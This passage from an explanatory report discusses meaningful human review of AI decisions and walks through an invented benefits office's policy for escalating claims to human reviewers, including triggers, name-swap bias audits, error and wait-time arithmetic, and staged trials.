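| Digital Services Act | Qualified staff | Supervise the decision on a complaint |
| California's privacy regulations | Someone who knows how to interpret the output | Analyse the output and any other relevant information, with authority to change the decision |

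Nearly all the detailed rules require the reviewer to have the power to disagree with the model. This excludes a clerk who may only forward the model's answers, but not a recruiter who could disagree and never does.

The more important difference is that the European guidance and California's regulations require the reviewer to look beyond the model's output, while Anthropic doesn't expressly require this. In the ICO's case study of candidates sorted into red, amber and green, the hiring manager was trained, could open every answer, and had authority to move a candidate from red to green, but he rejected most of the reds after a glance at the colour. He might pass Anthropic's test, depending on what "meaningfully" means, but he would fail California's test for those candidates.

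The unemployment referees in Nevada are a harder case. They are qualified, can change the draft ruling, and have the hearing transcript and the evidence. A referee who reads all of this in five minutes satisfies every definition in the table. A referee who reads only the draft fails the stricter ones, but her signature looks the same. None of the definitions sets a minimum time, and a minimum would be crude, since five minutes is plenty for some claims and far too little for others.

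A rule requiring a reviewer to consider other information also depends on that information existing. When a model screens a résumé, the only other information may be the résumé itself. The reviewer can check whether the model misread it, but can't discover that the engineer forgot to list SQL without contacting her. Only rules that let people give their side, such as the GDPR's safeguards, reliably bring new facts into the decision.

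All the definitions describe the reviewer's qualifications, powers or effort. None requires an operator to show that reviewers catch mistakes, though Ben Green thinks governments should demand this. A benefits office could comply with every rule in the table even if its qualified, attentive reviewers overturned as many correct decisions as wrong ones. The AI Act does require overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the screening experiments with volunteers and professionals suggest that awareness alone may not be enough.

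### Instructions to the models

Usage policies bind customers rather than models, but Anthropic and OpenAI publish separate documents about how their models should behave, which include some general guidance on involving people. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) asks the model to take special care with potentially destructive actions and to consider pausing for human confirmation before taking one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command for reconciling conflicting instructions and asks models working as agents to stay within an agreed scope.

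This guidance fits an agent about to delete a database better than one scoring a résumé, because deleting files is obviously drastic, while returning "not qualified" to an employer's software looks routine. The model may also lack information about whether a recruiter will read its answer or the software will automatically send a rejection. Neither company sets a confidence level below which its models must pass a decision about a person to a human.

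Models given a general instruction to be careful can still differ widely in when they escalate to a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, escalated at very different levels of accuracy. An employer that agrees to Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules therefore can't assume that the model will follow them on its behalf. If it wants a recruiter to review every rejected applicant, it has to build that step into its own software.

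## How to write and test a selective deferral policy

Laws and company rules require human review of some decisions, but the operator still has to choose exactly which cases to escalate and find out whether escalating them helps. The Millbrook Benefits Office, an agency invented for this example, pays a monthly housing allowance to low-income households and receives 10,000 claims every three months. Anyone who meets the published rules gets the allowance, so approving one household does not reduce what is available to others. A language model reads the claim form, payslips and lease, calculates the allowance, and estimates the probability that the claimant is eligible.

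### A policy for one benefits office

1. Reserved decisions. The model may not deny, reduce, stop or reclaim an allowance, or flag anyone for fraud. Only a reviewer may make an exception to the rules or decide a claim that mentions domestic abuse.
2. Automatic approval. The model may approve a claim for the full amount if it estimates the chance of eligibility at more than 92% and no reason for escalation applies.
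3. Escalation. The software sends a claim to a reviewer if the model's estimate is 92% or lower, if a required document is missing or two documents conflict, if the claimant would get less than she asked for, if she asks for a person, or if changing her name changes the result.
4. Random checks. Reviewers check a random 5% of automatic approvals after the first payment.
5. Reviewers. A trained benefits officer decides each escalated claim and may approve it, deny it or ask for more evidence. The office sets no target for agreeing with the model.
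6. What reviewers see. The reviewer sees the whole file and the reason for the escalation. She records a provisional decision before the software shows her the model's estimate, and contacts the claimant before denying a claim.
7. Time limits. The office pays automatic approvals within one day and decides escalated claims within 21 days.
8. Full queue. If reviewers can't meet the 21-day limit, the office pays a provisional allowance until they decide. It may lower the approval threshold to 76% but no further, and it may not let the model deny claims.
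9. Records. For each claim, the office keeps the model's version, instructions and estimate, the reason for any escalation, the reviewer's provisional and final decisions, any exception and who allowed it, and a list of what no person checked.
10. Notice. The claim form explains that a model reads claims and that anyone can ask for a person instead. A denial letter gives the reason, the evidence and the model's part in the decision.
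11. Appeal. A claimant has 60 days to appeal, free of charge, to a reviewer who had no part in the first decision.
12. Changes. The office tests the system again before it changes the model, the instructions or the threshold. A named official can stop automatic approvals at any time.

The split between approving and denying follows the usage policies of Google and Anthropic. An office that used OpenAI's models might have to drop automatic approval.

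Tan and colleagues proposed several of the other safeguards for AI-assisted peer review: random full reviews, a human judgement before the reviewer sees the AI's reasoning, a record of what no human evaluated, and disclosure of the AI's role. They also proposed reserving certain topics for people. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of the conference reviews they studied discussed ethics, so a rule learned from past reviews never referred ethics to a person. Always asking a person about it added one question per paper and otherwise changed the average error by at most 0.0071 points. Domestic abuse may be just as rare in benefit claims, and such a rule could overlook it as easily. Tan and colleagues tested their method only on old reviews and want a study with real reviewers before anyone uses it for consequential decisions.

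The clause on records draws on two other proposals. Roy and colleagues recommend recording evidence separately from authorised exceptions. If a supervisor waives the lease requirement for a claimant whose landlord has disappeared, the record should show that the requirement was waived, not that the claimant provided a lease. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) recommends logging which model answered each request and repeating an audit when the model changes.

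The notice and appeal clauses resemble existing legal rights, but their details are invented, as are the time limits, the provisional payments and the use of a name test on individual claims. With the costs assumed earlier for a benefits office, the cost rule gives a threshold of 92% if reviewers never make mistakes and 76% if they get 5% of claims wrong. Millbrook starts with the higher figure because it hasn't yet measured how often its reviewers make mistakes.

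### Choosing the triggers

A low estimate is the most obvious reason to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models use very different thresholds when they decide for themselves whether to escalate, and they recommend measuring a model's escalation behaviour before using the model. At Millbrook, the software compares the estimate with a 92% threshold, so the model doesn't make that decision. The office still has to check the estimates against past claims, and this trigger misses mistakes that come with a high estimate.

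Missing evidence needs a separate trigger because a model may not notice that it is missing. Roy and colleagues removed required qualifications from résumés and asked four models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. The models reliably noticed added qualifications, but they detected removed ones at rates ranging from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Ordinary software can do part of this job better by checking whether the claimant attached a payslip for each month. It can also text her immediately for a missing one, which might save her three weeks in the queue. Conflicts are harder to detect, since a lease and a bank statement may show different rents for a good reason.

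The trigger for adverse outcomes overlaps with the trigger for low estimates, because a claim the model would deny has a low estimated chance of eligibility. The adverse-outcome trigger matters most for partial approvals. The model might estimate a 99% chance that a claimant is eligible but calculate an allowance of $450 when she asked for $600. Without this trigger, the software could cut her rent money by a quarter without anyone reading her file.

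Claimants who ask for human review can provide facts that neither the model nor the software has, such as a job that ended yesterday. But this option helps only people who know to ask, and asking could turn a one-day approval into a 21-day wait. The form should therefore state both times next to the box for requesting review.

Random checks are the only trigger on the list that doesn't depend on the file or the claimant, so they are the best defence against confident mistakes, which a model may repeat in every similar claim. At Millbrook they aren't strictly escalations, because they happen after the model has decided and the claimant has her money. It would be hard to justify making her wait for a check that nothing in her claim prompted.

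If the model approves 6,000 claims in a quarter, a 5% sample contains 300. If 2% of approvals are wrong, reviewers should find about six mistakes in the sample. But six mistakes in 300 is consistent with a true error rate from about 0.9% to 4.3%, so one quarter's checks can reveal a serious failure but not a small rise in the error rate.

### Escalating when a name changes the result

For the name test, the software copies the claim, replaces the claimant's name with one that suggests a different race or gender, and runs the model on the copy. If only one version qualifies for automatic approval, a reviewer decides the claim.

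This test can miss a consistent bias. Suppose the model's estimate is always three points lower for claimants with Black-associated names. A claim at 99% under one name gets 96% under the other, and the model approves both. A claim at 80% gets 77%, and both versions go to a reviewer. The test flags only claims close to the 92% threshold. The bias could still influence a reviewer who sees the lower estimate, and it would affect many more claimants if the office raised the threshold to 97%. The test also leaves the claimant's dialect and address unchanged, so it can't detect bias based on either.

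The test can also flag a claim when the name has no effect. Suppose that, for 1,000 of the 10,000 claims, the model approves each claim on half of its runs, whatever the name. Two runs will then give different decisions on about 500 claims, and the software will send all of them to reviewers. Chance may also explain the large gaps between individual pairs of names in the audit by Roy and colleagues, who found no significant effect of caste overall.

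Millbrook could reduce the false alarms by running each claim five times under each name, and escalating only if all five runs under one name led to approval and none under the other did. For a claim on which every run is a coin toss, the chance of that is:

2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512

Only about two of the 1,000 undecided claims would then reach a reviewer by chance, but the office would pay for ten runs per claim and would miss most real effects. If changing the name cut the chance of approval from 80% to 40%, the stricter test would catch the effect in about one in 40 claims (0.8⁵ × 0.6⁵ = 2.5%).

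The nearest published method compares similar people instead of changing names. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that first looks for groups at risk of unfair treatment. In one example, a model predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree and for 40% of everyone else with one. For each person in such a group, the program then finds the most similar people in a favoured reference group, such as White men, and the most similar people outside it. If nine of ten in the reference group had good outcomes and five of ten of the others did, the difference is 40 percentage points. The program treats the prediction as unfair if this difference is above a chosen limit.

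| | Prediction looks fair | Prediction looks unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Model is confident | Prediction stands | Human decides |
| Model is uncertain | Human decides | Program reverses the prediction |

The reviewer receives the suspicious pattern and the similar cases, which gives her more to examine than a note that a name changed the answer. The method can also detect unfairness that doesn't depend on names. But it requires data on people's race and gender, and two people with similar records may differ in a relevant way the records leave out. Millbrook also couldn't use the automatic reversal, because it could turn an approval into a denial.

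For most offices, the name test is probably more useful for regularly auditing thousands of claims than for deciding whether to defer a single one. In an audit, random disagreements favour each group about equally often, so they mostly cancel out. But a reviewer with one file can't tell whether the name or chance changed the result.

### Trying the policy on 10,000 claims

Suppose the model approves 6,000 claims and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 120 mistakes. Reviewers decide the other 4,000 and get 5% wrong, which is 200. The total is 320 mistakes, or 3.2% of all claims.

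That figure means little without a comparison. In the table below, the model would have got 15% of the 4,000 escalated claims wrong, and reviewers get 5% wrong whichever claims they receive. The office escalates the claims with the lowest estimates first.

| Deferral rate | Model's mistakes | Reviewers' mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (model only) | 720 | 0 | 720 |
| 20% | 340 | 100 | 440 |
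| 40% | 120 | 200 | 320 |
| 60% | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| 80% | 15 | 400 | 415 |
| 100% (reviewers only) | 0 | 500 | 500 |

Selective deferral does better than either the model or the reviewers alone. Escalating 60% of claims instead of 40% slightly increases errors, because the model gets 3.5% of the additional 2,000 claims wrong, while the reviewers get 5% wrong.

It also helps to compare the policy with escalating claims at random. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) includes this test for programs that decline to make uncertain predictions, and finds that declining at random leaves the error rate unchanged. If Millbrook escalated a random 40% of claims, the model would keep a typical mix of claims and a 7.2% error rate. It would make 432 mistakes on its 6,000 claims and the reviewers would make 200 on theirs, for a total of 632. Escalating the right claims avoids about half of those mistakes.

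The figure of 500 mistakes for reviewers alone may be too high, since they might do much better on the 6,000 easy claims than on the difficult ones. If they got fewer than 2% of the easy claims wrong, having them decide every claim would produce fewer mistakes than the policy. To find out, Millbrook has to give its reviewers a sample of easy claims, because the ones it normally escalates are difficult.

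The kind of mistake also matters. The model can't deny anyone, so all 120 of its mistakes are wrongful approvals, and the other 5,880 claimants it approves are eligible. If reviewers decided these 6,000 claims and got 5% of the eligible ones and 5% of the ineligible ones wrong, they would deny 294 eligible households and pay six ineligible ones. At $2,000 for a wrongful denial and $500 for a wrongful approval, the model's mistakes cost $60,000 and the reviewers' would cost $591,000. To match the model, even before counting the cost of their time, reviewers could get at most about one in 200 of these claims wrong.

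### Who waits for a reviewer

Suppose the claimants belong to two groups of 5,000, and the office escalates 35% of claims from group A and 45% from group B. An automatic approval takes one day and a review takes 21, so the average waits are:

group A: 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 21 = 8 days

group B: 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 21 = 10 days

The waits of eight and ten days are averages. Each person waits either one day or 21, and 500 more people in group B than in group A wait 21 days for help with the rent. If the model and the reviewers are equally accurate for both groups, the error rates are 3.05% for A and 3.35% for B, so a report that covered only errors would show almost no difference between the groups.

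The longer waits could be illegal. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) argues that withholding a model's uncertain predictions from the people making decisions can amount to indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act. A claimant would have to show that a neutral rule, such as a confidence threshold, puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Sargeant and colleagues think longer processing and less consistent decisions would qualify. The operator could defend the rule as a proportionate way to reduce mistakes, but would have to explain why it hadn't chosen a less harmful alternative, such as correcting the model's estimates for the affected group. The argument is a legal analysis of invented cases about loans and sentencing, not a court ruling. The difference in treatment at Millbrook is larger than in those cases, because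 people outside the queue don't wait for a human at all.

Sargeant and colleagues prefer an approach they call selective friction, in which the decision-maker always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if it is uncertain. This avoids running two separate processes, but Millbrook would lose its one-day approvals. The flag could also prompt a biased reviewer to reject someone the model would have approved, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown it to improve decisions.

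Before changing any thresholds, Millbrook should find out which triggers cause the difference. If 350 of the extra 500 escalations in group B come from missing documents, a clearer form or a link to employers' payroll records may fix most of the problem. If those 350 come from low estimates for claims that turn out to be valid, the office needs to recalibrate the model.

Claimants also belong to more than one kind of group. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested programs that predict how pupils will answer questions and decline to predict in about 20% of cases. The rate was similar for girls, boys and pupils who hadn't given a gender (19–22%), but it rose with school year, from 15–18% for the youngest pupils to 22–29% for the oldest. The paper doesn't call this difference unfair, because the rates followed the difficulty of the predictions, but someone who checked only gender would have missed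 it.

An operator that wants equal deferral rates would generally need a different threshold for each group. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) gives a mathematical method for setting each group's rate while limiting differences in the predictions. Using this method to decide who gets a human reviewer would raise the same legal problem as any rule that treats people differently by race or gender. *FairlyUncertain* found that simply escalating more uncertain cases improved the balance of predictions between groups on some data and worsened it on other data, with no clear pattern, so it is not a substitute.

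### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Error at each deferral rate | Wrong final decisions by the model or a reviewer, divided by all claims |
| Errors and waits by group | The same error rate for each group, with its average wait and the share who wait for a reviewer |
| Decision flip rate | The share of matched pairs in which changing only the name changes the model's recommended decision |
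| Escalation flip rate | The share of matched pairs in which changing only the name changes whether a reviewer gets the claim |
| Reviewer overturn rate | The share of reviewed claims in which the reviewer's decision differs from the model's |

The office should plot the error curve separately for each group, because Jones and colleagues found that deferring more cases can lower the average error while helping one group far more than another.

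Most name-swap audits count only decision flips. Suppose the model puts a claimant's chance of eligibility at 94% under one name and 90% under another. It would recommend approval both times, so the decision flip rate misses the difference. But under the first name she gets her money tomorrow, while under the second her case is escalated to a human and she waits up to three weeks. The closest published measure comes from Morla and colleagues, who compared how often models asked for more information about each group. Millbrook also needs to count the direction of the flips. If 100 of 5,000 pairs favour the White name and 50 favour the Black name, the escalation flip rate is 3% and the gap is one percentage point.

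The overturn rate doesn't show whether reviewers are reducing mistakes. In the worked example, the model would have got 600 of the 4,000 escalated claims wrong. If reviewers correct 500 of those and wrongly overturn 100 right answers, 200 mistakes remain and the overturn rate is 15%. If they correct 300 and wrongly overturn 300, the rate is still 15%, but there are 600 mistakes, as many as before the review. The office has to recheck a sample of the overturned claims to tell these cases apart. It should also recheck some of the claims on which the reviewer agreed with the model, since both may have been wrong.

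### How many pairs an audit needs

A name-swap audit has to be large enough to detect the gap the office cares about. If *d* is the share of discordant pairs, in which the two names get different results, and *n* is the number of all pairs, the standard error of the measured gap, which is its typical chance variation, is about:

√(*d* / *n*)

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap *g* with the usual one-in-twenty standard for false alarms, the gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors. That number is the sum of 1.96, which sets the false-alarm rate, and 0.84, which provides the 80% chance of detection. Solving for *n* gives:

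*n* = 2.8² × *d* / *g*²

In the audit by Gao and colleagues, 5.8% of GPT-3.5-turbo's pairs were discordant. With that share, detecting a gap of one percentage point takes:

2.8² × 0.058 / 0.01² ≈ 4,500 pairs

About 264 of those pairs would be discordant. With a true gap of one point, roughly 155 would favour one name and 109 the other.

| True gap | Pairs needed if 2.3% are discordant | If 5.8% are discordant | If 15.2% are discordant |
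|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 450 | 1,140 | 2,980 |
| 1 point | 1,800 | 4,550 | 11,900 |
| 0.5 points | 7,200 | 18,200 | 47,700 |

Gemma-4-31B has the lowest share in the table and Llama-3.1-8B has the highest, both in the same audit. An office can't know its own share in advance, so it should run a few hundred pairs first and then calculate the full sample size.

These figures assume that each pair comes from a different claim. If the office makes four pairs from each claim, the results within a claim will tend to be similar, so the audit will need more pairs. If the correlation between those results is 0.2, the number of pairs needed rises by 60%, to about 7,300. Reporting results separately for women and men, or correcting for testing several groups, would raise it further.

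The model shouldn't pass just because an audit finds no significant gap, since a small audit will usually fail to find one. Vohra and Ravikiran set limits in advance and tested whether their data ruled out gaps that large. Millbrook could require the 95% confidence interval for the gap to lie entirely between −1 and +1 percentage points. With 4,550 pairs and a measured gap of zero, the interval would run from about −0.7 to +0.7, so the model would pass.

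### Outcomes nobody sees

Calculating any of the error rates so far requires knowing which decisions were right, but often the decision itself determines whether anyone finds out. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, for example, nobody learns whether he would have committed another crime if released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this the selective labels problem.

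Estimating the missing outcomes from similar people who had a favourable decision can mislead an analyst, because the judge may have seen something that isn't in the data, such as a family in court ready to take the defendant home. Two defendants with identical records may then have different risks, and the released defendant's outcome is a poor guide to the other's.

Benefits offices have a milder version of the problem, since eligibility depends on facts that someone can often check later. But a claimant who never sent her last payslip and didn't appeal stays in the records as ineligible, whether or not she was. A model tested on those records would be scored as correct for denying her claim. Wrongful approvals can also go unnoticed if nobody checks a claim after paying it.

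Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial remedy that uses differences in how strict decision-makers are. Suppose Millbrook assigns claims to its officers at random and later checks every approved claim against tax records.

| | Approved, out of 1,000 | Ineligible among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient officer | 900 | 90 |
| Strict officer | 800 | 70 |
| Lenient officer's approvals, minus the 100 the model ranks lowest | 800 | 40 |

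If 50 of the 100 claims the model removes were ineligible, 40 ineligible claims remain, and the model has done better than the strict officer at the same approval rate. This comparison uses only claims with known outcomes, but it depends on random assignment and can't show how the model would handle the 100 claims that even the lenient officer denied.

A more direct remedy is to investigate some of the denials. If reviewers deny 1,200 claims, the office could pick 200 at random and have another officer phone the claimants and collect the missing evidence. If 20 of the 200 are found eligible, the best estimate is 120 wrongful denials in total, with a plausible range of about 80 to 180. Some people won't answer the phone, and they may be the ones struggling the most.

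To learn what happens to people it normally turns away, the office could also approve a few doubtful claims at random and check them later. If it approved 100 claimants who each had a 50% chance of being eligible, it would pay about 50 people who don't qualify, at a cost of $25,000 using the earlier figure. An employer could similarly interview a few low-scoring applicants, but a court would find it much harder to justify releasing defendants at random.

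Successful appeals are the easiest evidence of wrongful denials to collect, but they come only from people with the time and confidence to appeal, so the actual number of wrongful denials is probably higher than the number of successful appeals.

### A trial in stages

Millbrook should begin by running the model on several thousand past claims, where its mistakes can't hurt anyone. Officers would recheck a random sample without seeing the original decisions, since those contain mistakes too. The office would use the results to calibrate the estimates, choose the threshold and run the name-swap audit. It should test the model through the software it will actually use. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that a model that passes an audit in one format may not pass in another, although they detected no difference when models returned their decisions through software commands instead of text.

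Next, the model would run on new claims for three months while reviewers decided every claim as before, without seeing its answers. This would reveal problems that testing on old files can't, such as a new form the model misreads, and show how many claims each trigger would escalate. It can't show whether reviewers would follow the model too readily, or how they would perform once they no longer handled the easy claims.

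Only a live trial can answer those questions. For the next three months, the office would randomly assign half of the claims to the new policy and the other half to reviewers alone. Officers who don't know which half a claim came from would then recheck a sample from each. They would need to recheck about 1,900 claims per half to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 5% from one of 3.2%. A smaller trial would take less work but could easily miss a real improvement or deterioration.

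If the same reviewers handle both halves of the trial, it will probably understate how much time the policy saves, because automatic approvals shorten the queue for everyone, including claimants in the comparison half. Assigning whole districts to one system or the other would avoid this, but the office would need many districts to make the comparison fair.

After the trial, the office would extend the policy to everyone and keep monitoring it. Before the launch, it should write down the results that would make it stop. The numbers below are invented for Millbrook.

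| What the office finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| The software denied a claim that no reviewer had seen | Stops automatic approvals the same day |
| At least 12 mistakes in the latest 300 random checks | Stops automatic approvals and finds the cause |
| A name-swap gap with a confidence interval entirely beyond one point | Stops automatic approvals and finds the cause |
| A difference of more than three days between groups' average waits | Reports the cause within a month, and stops if it can't explain the difference |
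| The provider has changed or replaced the model | Sends every claim to reviewers until the new version passes |

If the true error rate is still 2%, a quarter's checks have about a 2% chance of finding 12 or more mistakes. If the rate has risen to 5%, that chance is about 80%. A limit below 12 would catch problems sooner but cause more needless stoppages.

The policy includes the condition about changes to the model because an audit can go out of date even if the office does nothing. Over 13 months, Facchini sent 248,400 requests to models from five providers, asking them whether to invest in startups, and how much, while varying the founders' names and universities. With the main startup pitch, every model favoured founders from elite universities in every run. Across six different pitches, the preference was clear in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. But the size and form of the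 bias changed. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the same name a year later, but the advantage it gave founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of the original, and its overall pattern of biases was significantly different. Facchini couldn't establish why.

Checking only one outcome can make such a change look like an improvement. Among startups that got funding, the gap in the amount offered fell from about €30,400 with DeepSeek's model to €9,400 with its successor. But the gap in the chance of getting any funding rose from 7 percentage points to about 33. Millbrook would need to audit both who gets approved and how much they get.

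Providers may not give an office enough time to prepare for a model change. In October 2026 Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to a newer model. It disclosed the change in a changelog rather than in the model's responses. OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4.1, although its stated policy was six. An office that runs an open model on its own computers controls these changes. Other offices can request a fixed version where the provider offers one, and start testing when they receive any notice of a replacement.

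A new model could also change the reviewers' workload. In the tests by Morla and colleagues, the small Llama model's answer was to request more information in 42% to 50% of hiring cases, depending on the group, compared with 8% to 17% for Anthropic's Haiku.

Any of these stopping conditions would send all 10,000 claims a quarter to reviewers who normally handle 4,000. If Millbrook has cut its staff to match the smaller workload, the queue will grow by up to 6,000 claims a quarter, and managers will be under pressure to restart the model before anyone has found the fault. So before the office approves any claims automatically, it needs officers it can call back from other work and a budget for provisional allowances.
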